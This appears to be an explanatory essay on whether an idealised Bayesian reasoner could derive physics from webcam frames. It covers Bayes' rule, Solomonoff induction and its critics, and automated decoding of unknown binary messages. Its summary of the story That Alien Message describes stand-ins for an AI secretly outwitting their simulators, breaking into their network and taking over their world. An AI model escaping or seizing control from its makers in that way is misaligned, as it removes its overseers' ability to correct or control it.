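# Could a Single Bayesian Superintelligence Do All of Science?

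## The claim about a Bayesian mind and a webcam

Bayesian reasoning is a way of learning from evidence in which the reasoner gives each hypothesis a probability and revises the probabilities by a fixed rule as observations come in. Statisticians use it on particular problems, usually with a handful of hypotheses chosen beforehand. Writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether one idealised reasoner of this kind, starting from raw input, could do everything a human scientist does, including inventing new theories. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and the risks of AI, made a much-quoted claim about how far such a reasoner could get. It appears in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story that includes an essay.

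The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on our scale and one person in a thousand is as gifted as Einstein. Stars across the galaxy begin to brighten or dim, one each second, in a pattern that encodes still images of a universe with different physics. The images arrive ten years apart, and between them the planet's scientists work out much of that physics. They also conclude that slow-thinking aliens are running humanity's universe as a simulation, and they outwit the aliens before the aliens notice anything. The humans stand for an artificial intelligence and the aliens for its makers.

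Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his sensory data efficiently. A Bayesian superintelligence with a webcam, he writes, "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple. He says it might even guess the theory from one frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass. General relativity is Einstein's 1915 theory, which treats gravity as the curvature of space and time. Yudkowsky reasons that the physics of our universe is not very complicated in an absolute sense, and that mathematicians do not have to wait for data, as when Riemann worked out the geometry before Einstein had a use for it. He adds that the civilisation in his story would also think of the theory, given ten years for each frame. He is therefore comparing the superintelligence to a planet that thinks about a single picture for a decade, rather than to a person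 glancing at a video.

### Three readings of the claim

The sentence about the webcam could mean at least three things. It may mean only that general relativity is among the hypotheses the reasoner is considering. It could instead mean that the reasoner thinks the theory is probable, or that it knows the theory well enough to predict or build something with it.

Yudkowsky's wording supports the weakest of these. He says that general relativity would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" compared with Newtonian mechanics, but still under direct consideration. He would not have put it that way if he thought three frames made the theory probable. The story's ending gives less support to a stronger reading than it may seem to. The humans use what they have inferred to take over the aliens' world, but by then they have broken into the aliens' computer network and read their physics papers.

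Yudkowsky's critics mostly attack the stronger claims. titotal, a pseudonymous blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, takes the passage to mean that three frames would put Newton's law of gravity near the top of the reasoner's ranking, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would give general relativity a decently high probability. titotal concedes that "invent" could just mean writing down equations in idle play, as mathematicians do with exotic geometries, but sets that reading aside because a monkey at a typewriter could also produce Newton's equations without deducing anything, and because what matters is whether the knowledge could achieve something. In *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a pseudonymous computer scientist objects that three frames cannot show a reasoner which universe it lives in, and quotes Yudkowsky's sentence without the words about the dominant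 hypothesis. Readers took the claim in the strong sense from the start. In the comments on *That Alien Message*, a reader named Pearson proposed showing a real program three frames of a ball, and expected that, by Yudkowsky's reasoning, general relativity should come out as the most probable hypothesis.

The comparison with the monkey is not quite fair to the weak reading, because a hypothesis under consideration has a probability that the next observation can raise or lower, and the monkey's page does not. But a reasoner that considers every possible hypothesis has general relativity on its list before anyone switches the webcam on, so the third frame would contribute nothing. For the sentence to be a claim about evidence, "direct consideration" has to mean that the theory has become more probable than most of the other hypotheses. Yudkowsky does not say how much more probable.

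### Bayes' rule and bits of evidence

An example shows how evidence can make a hypothesis more probable. A builder's yard buys 80% of its crates of stone from a northern quarry and 20% from a southern one. Fossils occur in 10% of the northern stones and 40% of the southern stones. A geologist opens an unlabelled crate, takes out one stone and finds a fossil in it. Which quarry did the crate come from?

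Before looking, the geologist should give the northern quarry a probability of 0.8 and the southern quarry 0.2. These are the priors, the probabilities of the hypotheses before the data. The likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the data actually observed, here 0.1 for the northern quarry and 0.4 for the southern. Bayes' rule is to multiply each prior by its likelihood and then rescale the results so that they add up to one:

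P(H | e) = P(e | H) × P(H) / P(e)

Here H is a hypothesis, e is the evidence, and P(e) is the sum of the products over all the hypotheses. Both products are 0.08, so each quarry has a posterior probability (the probability after the data) of 0.5. The fossil is four times as common in southern stone, but the geologist should still be undecided because southern crates were rare to begin with.

Bayesian updating is easier to calculate with odds. *Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) explains that the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the ratio of the likelihoods, and that taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is a bit of evidence, which doubles the odds of one hypothesis against another. The fossil multiplied the odds on the southern quarry by four, from 1:4 to 1:1, so it supplied two bits. A second fossil from the same crate would supply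 two more and raise the odds to 4:1. A second stone without a fossil would instead lower the probability of the southern quarry to 40%.

By the same arithmetic, the readings of the webcam claim require different amounts of evidence. *Amount of Evidence* argues that an improbable or complicated hypothesis needs a good deal of evidence just to stand out from its competitors, before anyone is justified in believing it. As an illustration, if a theory starts at odds of one to a million, about ten bits of evidence would raise it to one in a thousand, where a reasoner with a long shortlist might notice it. Bringing it to even odds would take about twenty bits in total.

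In everyday use, "bit" also means a binary digit, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. A webcam frame may hold millions of binary digits and still provide no evidence for choosing between Newton's and Einstein's theories, if both give that frame the same probability.

Yudkowsky accepts that a finite amount of data limits what anyone can learn from it. His version of the limit is that one more binary digit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. The reason is simple when every hypothesis predicts the next digit with certainty. Let the hypotheses that predict a 1 have total probability p. A 1 then eliminates 1 − p of the probability and a 0 eliminates p, so the reasoner should expect to eliminate

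p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p),

which is never more than one half. An unexpected digit can eliminate far more, but by definition the reasoner does not often meet one. Yudkowsky adds that a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and that a digit carries none about a quantity with which it has no correlation.

He replies to people who cite the limit as an objection that it is very high. The first image in the story has 4,194,304 binary digits, far more than it takes to write down the laws of physics. If none of the digits were redundant, they could in principle pick out one hypothesis from 2^4,194,304 equally probable ones. But neighbouring pixels in a real picture are highly redundant, and many of the rest have no bearing on gravity. The calculation also leaves open where the hypotheses and their priors come from. Arthur Frost adapted the story for an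 animated film in 2024, and Yudkowsky reviewed the text. Frost's version omits the webcam sentence and makes a prior explicit by having the scientists start from the assumption that simple mathematical patterns govern the data. Without that prior, the images would not favour a law of motion over a bare list of pixels.

### The ideal reasoner

Yudkowsky's candidate for the ideal is Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It is Bayesian prediction over all computable hypotheses, with shorter programs given more prior weight. A theorem guarantees that its predictions converge on the right ones if one of the programs correctly describes the source of the data. No computer can carry it out exactly. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, combines Solomonoff induction with choosing actions that maximise reward. *Dreams of AIXI* describes it as a brute-force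 search, with unlimited computing power, through the programs that fit all the data so far. Like Solomonoff induction, AIXI is uncomputable, but *I dream of AIXI* mentions a variant that tests only as many programs as time allows.

For either ideal, a hypothesis has to predict the reasoner's input, and general relativity alone does not predict any pixels. It has to be combined with a bridge rule, the part of a hypothesis that specifies how physical events produce that input. For a webcam, the bridge rule would cover the lens, the sensor, the file format and the camera's place in the scene.

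### What scientific reasoning consists of

Weighing hypotheses is only one of the things scientists do. The history of gravitation has examples of at least seven distinct tasks.

1. Interpreting observations. The astronomers who photographed the eclipse of 1919 had specks on a glass plate, and had to read them as the positions of stars.
2. Modelling how things change. Anyone who knows that a falling apple gains the same speed in every second can predict its path, with or without an explanation of why it falls.
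3. Proposing theories, as Einstein did when he put Riemann's geometry to work on gravity.
4. Deriving predictions. It takes a long calculation to get from Einstein's equations to the result that starlight grazing the Sun should bend by 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth of a degree.
5. Weighing theories against each other. A Newtonian calculation gives about half that deflection, so the photographs could favour one theory over the other.
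6. Designing experiments. The pull between two objects on a table is far too weak to notice by accident, and Henry Cavendish needed special apparatus to measure it.
7. Noticing that every current theory fails. Mercury's orbit drifts slightly faster than Newton's theory allows, and nineteenth-century astronomers looked for an unseen planet before anyone blamed the theory.

Bayes' rule by itself covers only weighing theories against the evidence. Solomonoff induction handles several of the other tasks through its list of programs. The list already contains every computable theory, so nobody has to propose one. Running a program produces the theory's predictions, and each program's bridge rule interprets the input. But Solomonoff induction can't choose experiments, because it predicts without acting, which is one reason for bringing in AIXI.

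The last task fits the scheme least well. If the geologist's crate had come from a third quarry that nobody had thought of, Bayes' rule would still divide all the probability between the northern and southern quarries, and after enough stones the geologist might become confident in one of them. A reasoner whose list contains every computable hypothesis is less exposed to this error, but a machine that can hold only a short list is as exposed as the geologist.

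### Two senses of "could"

That difference between the ideal and the machine matters because "a Bayesian superintelligence could infer this" may be a claim about data or about computers. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* gives an example of each kind of limit. If we know only that the first of someone's three siblings is male and the second female, no intelligence can infer the sex of the third. The post calls the most that anyone could infer from given data the "maximum inference". A map and a list of cities, by contrast, determine the shortest round trip through all of them, and a computer could in principle find it by checking every route. Twenty cities have about 6 × 10^16 routes, but two hundred have about 10^372, which is more than any physical machine could check. Cleverer methods exist, but data can still imply more than a machine can extract from them. The post grants that the analogy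 with discovering gravity is loose, since nobody has stated "discover gravity" as an exact computational problem.

Yudkowsky distinguishes his webcam reasoner from the theoretical limit, Solomonoff induction, which he describes as using infinite computing power to simulate every simple universe and look for those that contain an Earth with the right flickering stars. He says that his fictional scientists do not come near that limit. He would like to say that no one, not even a Bayesian superintelligence, will ever come close to using its sensory data efficiently. He does not assert this because he does not trust his ability to set limits on such a mind, though he would bet money on it at odds that are not very extreme. His webcam reasoner is therefore meant to be much better than Einstein but far short of the ideal, and he does not say how much computation it has.

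The critic titotal argues that the frames lack the necessary information, so even a perfect reasoner would need real experiments. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* supposes that three frames do contain enough information, but still denies that any superintelligence could derive the theory from them, because a system that starts with no knowledge has to build each inference on earlier ones and cannot skip steps. A commenter on Frost's adaptation objects that the humans in the story have a whole universe to compute with and can run physical experiments in it for thousands of years, whereas an AI has only the hardware that people give it.

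## Weighing every computable hypothesis

The geologist had to choose which quarries to consider and what probabilities to start from, because Bayes' rule does not determine either. Solomonoff developed Solomonoff induction, a theory of inductive reasoning (reasoning from observations to conclusions they do not logically guarantee), to settle both questions in general. According to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, a memorial article, he published the basic ideas in a November 1960 report and hoped to overcome shortcomings in the inductive logic of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap.

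### From programs to predictions

The construction needs a universal machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program written as a string of binary digits. The observations must also be a string of binary digits, such as a camera feed. The reasoner then takes four steps.

1. Feed every possible program to the machine. Most print nothing useful, and some go on printing forever.
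2. Give each program a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits, so that every extra bit halves the weight.
3. Discard the programs whose output contradicts the data so far.
4. Predict the next digit with the programs that remain. The probability of a 1 is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs whose next digit is 1.

The total weight of the programs that fit the data x is

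M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p, and "minimal" means that p would no longer print x if it lost its last digit. Without that condition, the sum would also count every copy of p with useless digits added to the end. The probability that the next digit is 1 is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 is the data followed by a 1.

Suppose the data are 0101 and only two programs fit them, though on a real universal machine infinitely many would. One program has 6 bits and prints 01 over and over, while the other has 9 bits and prints 0101 followed by nothing but 1s. Their weights are 1/64 and 1/512, so the first has eight times the weight of the second, and the reasoner assigns probability 8/9 to the next digit being 0. If the next digit is 1, the reasoner discards the first program. This is Bayes' rule with the weights as priors and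 likelihoods of 1 or 0.

Samuel Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, derive the weights from indifference between programs rather than simply assuming a preference for short ones. If all programs of some great length are equally probable, many of them begin with the same short program, because any digits can follow it. The short program's weight is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each digit. They regard this as a justification of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

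Chance events need no separate treatment. A program that copies the rest of its input to its output can print any series of coin tosses. Each toss adds one bit to the program and so halves its weight, as it should for a fair coin. An alternative formula uses probabilistic hypotheses. It adds up the probabilities that the hypotheses give to the data, weighting each hypothesis ν by 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal computer. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) uses both forms and notes that they agree up to a constant factor.

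### A limit on the total error

Let μ be the true source of the data, which may involve chance, and suppose that some program can compute its probabilities. Since μ is one of the hypotheses, M(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives to x. We can measure a predictor's surprise by giving it a penalty of −log₂ q whenever it gave probability q to the digit that then arrived. Taking logarithms of the bound on M(x) then limits the reasoner's total penalty. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows in a short derivation that, on any data, this total exceeds a rival program's by less than the length of that program. So knowing μ from the start would lower the reasoner's total penalty by at most about K(μ) bits, however long the data went on.

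Solomonoff's convergence theorem of 1978 expresses the same limit in terms of squared errors. At each step, take the difference between the reasoner's probability for a 1 and the true probability, and square it. The expected sum over all time satisfies

Σ E[(M(1 | past) − μ(1 | past))²] ≤ K(μ) ln 2 / 2.

Rathmanner and Hutter's version has an additional constant that depends on the machine, which the following example ignores.

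Suppose the shortest program for the source is 10,000 bits long, the equivalent of 1,250 typed characters. The sum is then at most 10,000 × 0.693 / 2, or about 3,466. Each prediction that misses the true probability by more than one half adds more than one quarter to the sum, so the reasoner should expect to make fewer than about 13,900 such errors ever. One uncompressed colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, holds 7,372,800 digits, so even if all these errors fell within a single frame, they would affect less than 0.2% of it.

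If the source has no randomness, a simpler argument gives a slightly better figure. Whenever the reasoner gives the actual digit a probability below one half, more than half of the remaining weight belongs to programs that have just failed and are eliminated. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 2^(−10,000), the weight of the true program, so this can happen at most 10,000 times. The argument depends on weighing all the remaining hypotheses together. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* notes that a method that follows only the best hypothesis may eliminate just that one after a mistake, and that the error bound for such a method is exponentially worse.

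When the source is noisy, even someone who knows μ keeps making mistakes. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* proves that the number of extra mistakes the reasoner makes grows only as the square root of the number made by someone who knows μ.

### Good predictions without the true theory

For a webcam, 10,000 bits is a low estimate. The source μ is whatever produces the camera's digits, so K(μ) has to cover the laws of physics, the scene and the bridge rule, and the laws may well be the shortest part. Random noise in the sensor adds little to K(μ), because a short program can describe how the noise is distributed. But no reasoner can predict the individual digits that the noise affects.

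Rathmanner and Hutter give an example in which the source repeatedly sends the same complex image, with a complexity of about a million bits. The theorem alone would allow about a million errors. A second theorem limits the remaining errors by an amount that depends on the complexity of the source given the data already seen. Once the reasoner has seen the image, a program only has to copy it, so this limit is very small. The reasoner would then predict every later frame almost perfectly, without any theory of what the picture shows. Most of a video of a falling apple is like this, since only the pixels near the apple change much between frames.

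The two theorems also don't identify the true theory, because data that two programs predict equally well leave the ratio of their weights unchanged. If the shortest program using Einstein's equations were 300 bits longer than its Newtonian rival, its weight would stay at 2^(−300) times the rival's until the camera recorded something the two predicted differently. If that never happened, the low weight would not make the reasoner's predictions any worse.

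Rathmanner and Hutter accept this emphasis on prediction, saying that from a purely utilitarian point of view only the predictions matter, not the models. They also argue that any inductive problem can be turned into a problem of predicting a sequence. This is reasonable if the reasoner only has to predict its own input, but scientists also use theories to answer questions about things they have not observed. If the webcam feed never shows Mercury or anything that depends on it, the theorem doesn't guarantee a correct answer when someone asks the reasoner about Mercury's orbit.

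### Hutter's case for the method

Hutter claims much more for Solomonoff induction than the theorem alone supports. In the abstract of *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007), he says that Solomonoff completed the Bayesian framework with a unique and universal choice of hypotheses and priors. Rathmanner and Hutter conclude that the method solves the problem of inductive inference.

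Supporters of Solomonoff's prior argue, in part, that it avoids problems that other priors create. If a statistician treats every proportion of black ravens from 0 to 1 as equally probable, the exact proportion 1 has a prior probability of zero, so no number of black ravens can make "all ravens are black" probable. Solomonoff's prior gives this hypothesis a positive weight because 1 is a simple number, and its posterior probability approaches certainty if every raven observed is black.

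A related difficulty is what probability to give a theory that someone invents after seeing the data. Rathmanner and Hutter give it a prior based on its complexity, regardless of when it was invented, and update on the old evidence as if the theory had been there from the beginning. A theory that writes the data into its assumptions has to be about as long as the data, so it gets a very small prior. They mention the epicycles that ancient astronomers added to keep the planets on perfect circles.

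They also argue that the method does not depend heavily on the world being computable. If any computable predictor does well on an incomputable source, Solomonoff's will too.

The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, doubts that simplicity contributes much to these results. The predictions converge because every hypothesis has some weight, so any other weighting that left no hypothesis at zero would converge as well. He also points out that the same family of priors arises from starting points other than fair coin tosses, and that the priors can then no longer be interpreted in terms of short programs. However, the bound is small only if the true source has a large weight, so a preference for short programs helps a great deal in a world that short programs describe well. The mathematics does not show that ours is such a world, although the success of physics is some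 evidence for it.

### The choice of machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and every universal machine has its own language. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the example of ten zeros in a row. On an ordinary machine, the program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. On some other machines it is longer, and a reasoner who measured length on one of those could expect a 1 next. Neth compares this to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the word "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, and the observations alone do not favour either description.

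The standard reply begins with the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff also proved. Any universal machine can run another's programs through an interpreter, so changing the machine changes complexities by no more than the length of the interpreter. This constant is the same for all data, so it matters less as the data grow. But it can be large compared with the evidence on a particular question. If each machine needs a 1,000-bit interpreter to run the other's programs, two theories that are equally complex on one machine could differ by up to 2,000 bits on the other. It would then take 2,000 bits of evidence to make up the difference, and a few frames of video might not supply that much about gravity.

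Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that for any string, there is a machine on which its complexity is 1. They consider such machines pathological and propose using only natural ones, which have a short interpreter on some agreed reference machine. They concede that nobody has agreed on the reference machine, and that choosing the most natural one would be circular. They also suggest putting prior knowledge, perhaps all of existing science, at the start of the reasoner's data. The sequence would then be long from the start, and the choice of machine would hardly affect the reasoner's predictions. That may be good advice for building a useful system, but a reasoner that is supposed to work out physics from raw input can't be given this knowledge.

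Sterkenburg adds that the guarantee depends on choosing the machines before the data. For two fixed machines, the difference in complexity stays within a constant as the data grow, but choosing the machines after the data can make it arbitrarily large. The predictions of two Solomonoff priors agree in the long run with probability one, but on some sequences they never do. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* points out that some predictors have the same optimality properties as Solomonoff's without being Solomonoff priors on any universal machine, so those properties do not single out his method either. These results make it hard to accept Hutter's word "unique".

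### Putnam's diagonal argument

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam published a more basic objection in 1963, before Solomonoff's main paper, as a criticism of Carnap. He thought that a universal method of induction should eventually detect every computable pattern, and that it should itself be computable, since otherwise nobody could use it. He then proved that no method can meet both conditions.

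For any computable method that gives a probability to the next binary digit, there is a computable sequence whose pattern the method never learns. A program can generate this sequence by repeatedly running the method on the digits so far and adding whichever digit the method gives the lower probability, or 0 if the two are equal. The method therefore never gives the actual next digit a probability above one half. If it always gives both digits a probability of one half, for example, the sequence is all zeros.

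Solomonoff's reasoner meets the first condition but not the second. A computer can approximate M(x) by running more and more programs for longer and adding the weight of each one whose output begins with x. This running total rises towards M(x) without ever passing it. Sterkenburg explains why this does not support the defence that the reasoner only just fails. A prediction is the ratio of M(x1) to M(x), and as the running totals for both rise, their ratio can move in either direction.

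He proves this with another diagonal argument. Suppose a computer could approximate the predictions steadily from below. It could then print 1s until the approximation showed that another 1 had a probability above one half, print a 0 instead, and start again. The sequence would be computable, yet the reasoner would be badly wrong at infinitely many places, which contradicts the convergence theorem.

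Someone who used the running totals would have to decide when to stop and make a prediction. If a program makes that decision, the whole procedure is computable, so Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program could make it, no computer could carry out the method. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

He also considers the more modest aim of doing as well as any method that a person or machine could actually use, which has the advantage of not assuming that nature is computable. A reasoner that combines the predictions of all computable methods achieves this aim, because its total penalty exceeds that of any one method by at most a constant. But the combination is not computable, so no person or machine could use it. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) is about further limits on computable inductive logics.

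### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of Solomonoff induction respond to objections about the choice of machine by saying that different priors converge, and to objections about incomputability by saying that computable approximations exist. Neth argues that they cannot use both replies.

Any approximation that can be run is computable, so by Putnam's argument it gives some computable sequence a probability of zero. A second approximation may give that sequence a positive probability and exclude a different one. The proof that Solomonoff priors converge requires them to give zero probability to the same events, which these two approximations do not. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that such a pair may have some probability of moving towards maximal disagreement as shared data accumulate. The effect of choosing one machine over another could then last forever.

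Neth argues that if we accepted only approximations that exclude the same sequences, they would all rule out some computable patterns in advance, which a universal method was not supposed to do. He also doubts that a physical system could hold a prior it has no way of computing, so he is not persuaded by the objection that a reasoner might hold the true Solomonoff prior and use approximations only to report it.

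The dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who wants a guarantee that covers every computable source. But two approximations that both give some weight to the true source will still converge on its predictions, and therefore on each other's. A physical reasoner with a webcam mainly needs to be able to represent a hypothesis that is true of its input, or close enough to be useful.

### An ideal to approximate

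Hutter and Rathmanner's remaining defence is that an ideal can be useful even if nobody can attain it. They call the method a "gold standard", Solomonoff's phrase, and compare it to chess, where searching every line of play to the end would give perfect moves. No computer can do that, but Deep Blue searched part of the game tree and beat the world champion in 1997.

Sterkenburg does not think the ideal gives comparable guidance. He shows that any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction under some choice of universal machine and limit on computation. Aiming to approximate the ideal therefore does not rule out any computable method. Every approximation also loses the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive, and the theory does not indicate which ones will do better in the short run. He thinks the advice to approximate the ideal amounts to little more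 than including as many hypotheses as possible.

He applies this criticism to recent work on neural networks. In 2025 Chris Mingard and colleagues reported that networks with randomly chosen parameters tend to compute simple functions, as measured by a standard compression algorithm, and they saw a resemblance to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but thinks the comparison adds little. He thinks they found a particular inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner favour some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well. Every computable learner has one, and he recommends asking which kinds of data it suits.

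## Reading a camera feed without knowing its format

A camera sends a string of binary digits with nothing to mark where a pixel, a row or a frame begins, and a reasoner may not even know that the string came from a camera. Solomonoff's reasoner needs no special method to find the format, because some of its programs contain the right bridge rule. A physical machine has to work out the format from regularities it can measure.

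### From digits to a grid

*That Alien Message* works through an example in which astronomers record the brightening and dimming of stars as binary digits, one per second. The first clue to the format comes within 96 seconds, because the second group of 32 digits differs from the first in only seven places, and the third differs from the second in nine. Two unrelated series of 32 fair coin tosses would differ in 16 places on average, and in seven or fewer only about once in 950 attempts. The match is weaker evidence than those odds suggest, because 12 of the first 16 digits represent brightening. If three quarters of all the digits did, unrelated groups would differ in about 12 places, but a chance match still would not recur in group after group.

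A machine could find 32 without guessing it. It would compare every digit with the one k places later, count the matches, and repeat this for each value of k. The matches would peak at 32 and its multiples. There would be another strong peak at 16,384, because the message begins to approximately repeat itself at digit 16,385, after four and a half hours. Since 16,384 is 512 × 32, each 32-digit group resembles the one 512 groups later as well as the one next to it. A picture with 512 cells per row would produce this pattern, because a cell usually resembles the cells beside and below it.

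Some 8-digit combinations are more common than others, but only if each 32-digit group is cut into four equal parts. The scientists take the four parts to be colours, and infer that the senders have four kinds of colour receptor. They then look for the way of reading eight digits as a whole number that gives neighbouring cells the closest values. The best one is an unfamiliar code for the numbers from −64 to 191. The stars stop flickering after 256 rows, when the scientists have received 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 digits in about seven weeks.

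All of these steps rely on neighbouring cells being alike. If the senders had shuffled the cells, a single picture would have no peak at 16,384. Given many pictures shuffled the same way, a machine could still reconstruct the grid by finding which cells tend to change together.

### Automating the search

Zenil, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction*, automated the search for the row length. They used the message that the Arecibo radio telescope sent into space in 1974, a picture made of 1,679 binary digits. That number is the product of two primes, 23 and 73, which was meant as a hint. Their program arranged the digits in rows of every possible length without using the hint, allowing up to 1% of the digits to be left over. It estimated the Kolmogorov complexity of each arrangement by cutting it into small blocks and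 looking up each block in a table, which the researchers had compiled by running very small programs. Most arrangements looked like noise, but the correct one, with 23 columns, was among the least complex. When they replaced 3% of the picture with random digits, a small dip in complexity was still visible at 23, but it disappeared with more noise. Enlarging the picture by turning each digit into a block of 36 copies made the method much more robust.

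Zenil, Abrahão and Ozelim (2024), in *Non-Random Data Encodes Its Geometric and Topological Dimensions*, extended the method to a three-dimensional scan of a knee and found the expected spikes at 64 and its multiples. They describe the method as independent of any choice of prior or programming language. But it assumes that the message is compressible, and the 2023 paper also assumes that the sender is not trying to deceive the receiver. According to the 2023 paper, the meaning of the Arecibo drawings would be essentially impossible to recognise without human context.

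Exercises with human decoders also suggest that the layout is easier to find than the meaning. In *Decryption of messages from extraterrestrial intelligence using the power of social media*, Heller (2018) reported on a message he had invented and posted online. It had 1,902,341 digits, the product of 7, 359 and 757, so it could be read as seven pages. In *René Heller's SETI Decrypt Challenge*, a physics forum discussion, one reader with a lot of practice in binary numbers said decoding it took a few hours.

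The art project A Sign in Space was harder. In May 2023 a European spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a message that the artist Daniela de Paulis had composed with two collaborators. Scientific American reports that one of them, the astronomer Roy Smits, made it more mathematical and much harder to crack. According to Slashdot, a community of 5,000 volunteers extracted the message from the radio data in ten days. De Paulis didn't receive the solution until June 2024, when Ken and Keli Chaffin found that the picture it contained represented five amino acids. Decoding the message took about a year even though the volunteers shared a planet, a chemistry and a visual system with the sender.

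### From pictures to solid objects

From the first grid in the story, the scientists develop two main theories. One is that it shows objects in a five-dimensional space, projected onto a flat surface. The other is that it is the starting state of a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. The scientists work for ten years without settling which is right, then settle it using the first 128 digits of the second grid. Those digits fit small movements of the supposed objects and look nothing like the next state of any of the leading automata.

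A program that represents objects can describe movement in fewer digits than one that redraws every frame. Suppose a patch of 1,000 cells shifts across the grid between two frames. Writing the patch out again takes up to 32,000 digits. A program that has stored the patch only needs to specify how far it moved, which takes fewer than 20 digits on a grid of 512 by 256, and describe any newly visible background. Each digit saved doubles a program's weight in Solomonoff's scheme, so programs with persistent objects soon outweigh those that redraw everything.

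When one patch passes in front of another, the hidden cells later reappear much as they were, so the shortest program will tend to store both patches and which one is nearer. Flat cut-outs at different distances would explain this as well as solid objects would. Solid shapes become the better hypothesis only when an object turns or the camera moves, because one three-dimensional model can then replace many separate views, and nearby things shift across the picture more than distant ones.

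A reasoner that had never seen a three-dimensional space would still need the idea of projection to interpret the feed. Yudkowsky argues that mathematicians in its world would have invented projection anyway, along with vector spaces. Projection is short to program, since a basic ray tracer, which draws a scene by following straight lines from a viewpoint, fits in a few dozen lines of code.

### The contest of 2022

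In the summer of 2022, readers of the online forum LessWrong tried a small version of the story's task. The organiser posted a file of 134,080 binary digits, which turned out to be 2,095 numbers of 64 digits each. Participants had two weeks to describe the process that had generated the file, and they solved it in two days.

A short program had produced the numbers from a queue that started with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5. At each step it read the first two numbers in the queue, x and y.

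1. If either was larger than 2 in absolute value, the program removed x and put x/2 at the end.
2. Otherwise it removed both and put xy + 1, x − y and y − x at the end.

The file lists every number that passed through the queue, in order. Because 2.1 is too large, the first two steps halve 1.3 and 2.1 and add the results, 0.65 and 1.05, to the queue. The third step takes −0.5 and 0.65 from the queue and adds 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15.

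The participants began with the kind of statistics that the story describes. A standard compression program reduced the file to 59% of its size, so the data were not random. Each digit matched the one before it 55% of the time and the one 64 places earlier 68% of the time. One participant then read each group of 64 digits as a double-precision floating-point number, the usual format computers use for fractions. All the values fell between about −4 and 4.2, and the first few were short decimals. Others noticed that many numbers were followed by their negatives. The winner saw that some numbers were half of earlier ones, worked out the other rules by trial and error, and wrote a program that reproduced the file exactly.

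Several participants thought the task was too easy, because the numbers were in a standard format that programmers already know and the file contained the whole history of the system rather than a few measurements of something larger. The organiser agreed with both criticisms and regretted the choice of format, but still counted the speed of the solution as a point in favour of intelligence. A webcam reveals much less, because it records only the light from a small part of the world, and most of what determines the next frame never appears in the picture.

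*Challenge: A Much More Alien Message* set a harder task. The program behind the new file was about as short as the first one and used only whole-number arithmetic, logic and arrays, but it took nearly ten minutes to run on a laptop. The task's author would have been "shocked" if anyone had solved it, and nobody in the discussion below the post did. Readers may not have tried very hard after the effort they had just spent on the first contest, so the lack of a solution is weak evidence. The author said the first contest was too easy because each number in its file depended simply on two earlier ones, and the standard format made the numbers easy to identify.

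### Can anyone decode an arbitrary file?

The first contest grew out of an argument on the same forum about whether a superintelligence could infer physics from a picture of an apple. One commenter thought a mathematically inclined programmer with enough time could do the early steps. The programmer would notice that the data nearly repeat every three bytes and every row, guess that they form a grid with three channels, and try out simple programs that might have drawn it. A program that drew a red sphere between a green plane and a blue one would match a photograph of an apple on a lawn surprisingly well for its length. The commenter predicted that in a contest to compress data from an unfamiliar sensor, the best entries would contain a model of the scene and a table of corrections.

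An opponent who knew how people reverse-engineer file formats replied that this brief description left out an enormous search. If a pixel has 64 bits, there are 1,953 ways to divide it into three channels, 39,711 into four and 595,665 into five. A decoder would also have to consider other pixel sizes, headers of unknown length and every possible image width. Video is normally compressed as well, and many professional cameras save pictures in undocumented, manufacturer-specific formats.

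These numbers overstate the difficulty, because a decoder does not have to test complete formats one at a time. It can find the pixel size and the row length separately by counting matches at each spacing, without first knowing how the pixel is divided. For a file as long as the first grid, checking every spacing up to 100,000 takes about 4 × 10^11 comparisons, which a desktop computer can do in minutes.

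The opponent also argued that a decoder can recover structure without meaning. For example, a slowly changing 4-byte value in a spacecraft's file could be a pressure, two thermometer readings stored side by side, or a raw voltage that can't be interpreted without the manufacturer's calibration table. More data of the same kind may not settle the question. Engineers who face an unknown format usually have the software that writes it, so they can change an input and see which bytes change. This is a good objection to the expectation that physical units can be read from a file. It matters less for a picture, where the positions of thousands of similar sensors are informative.

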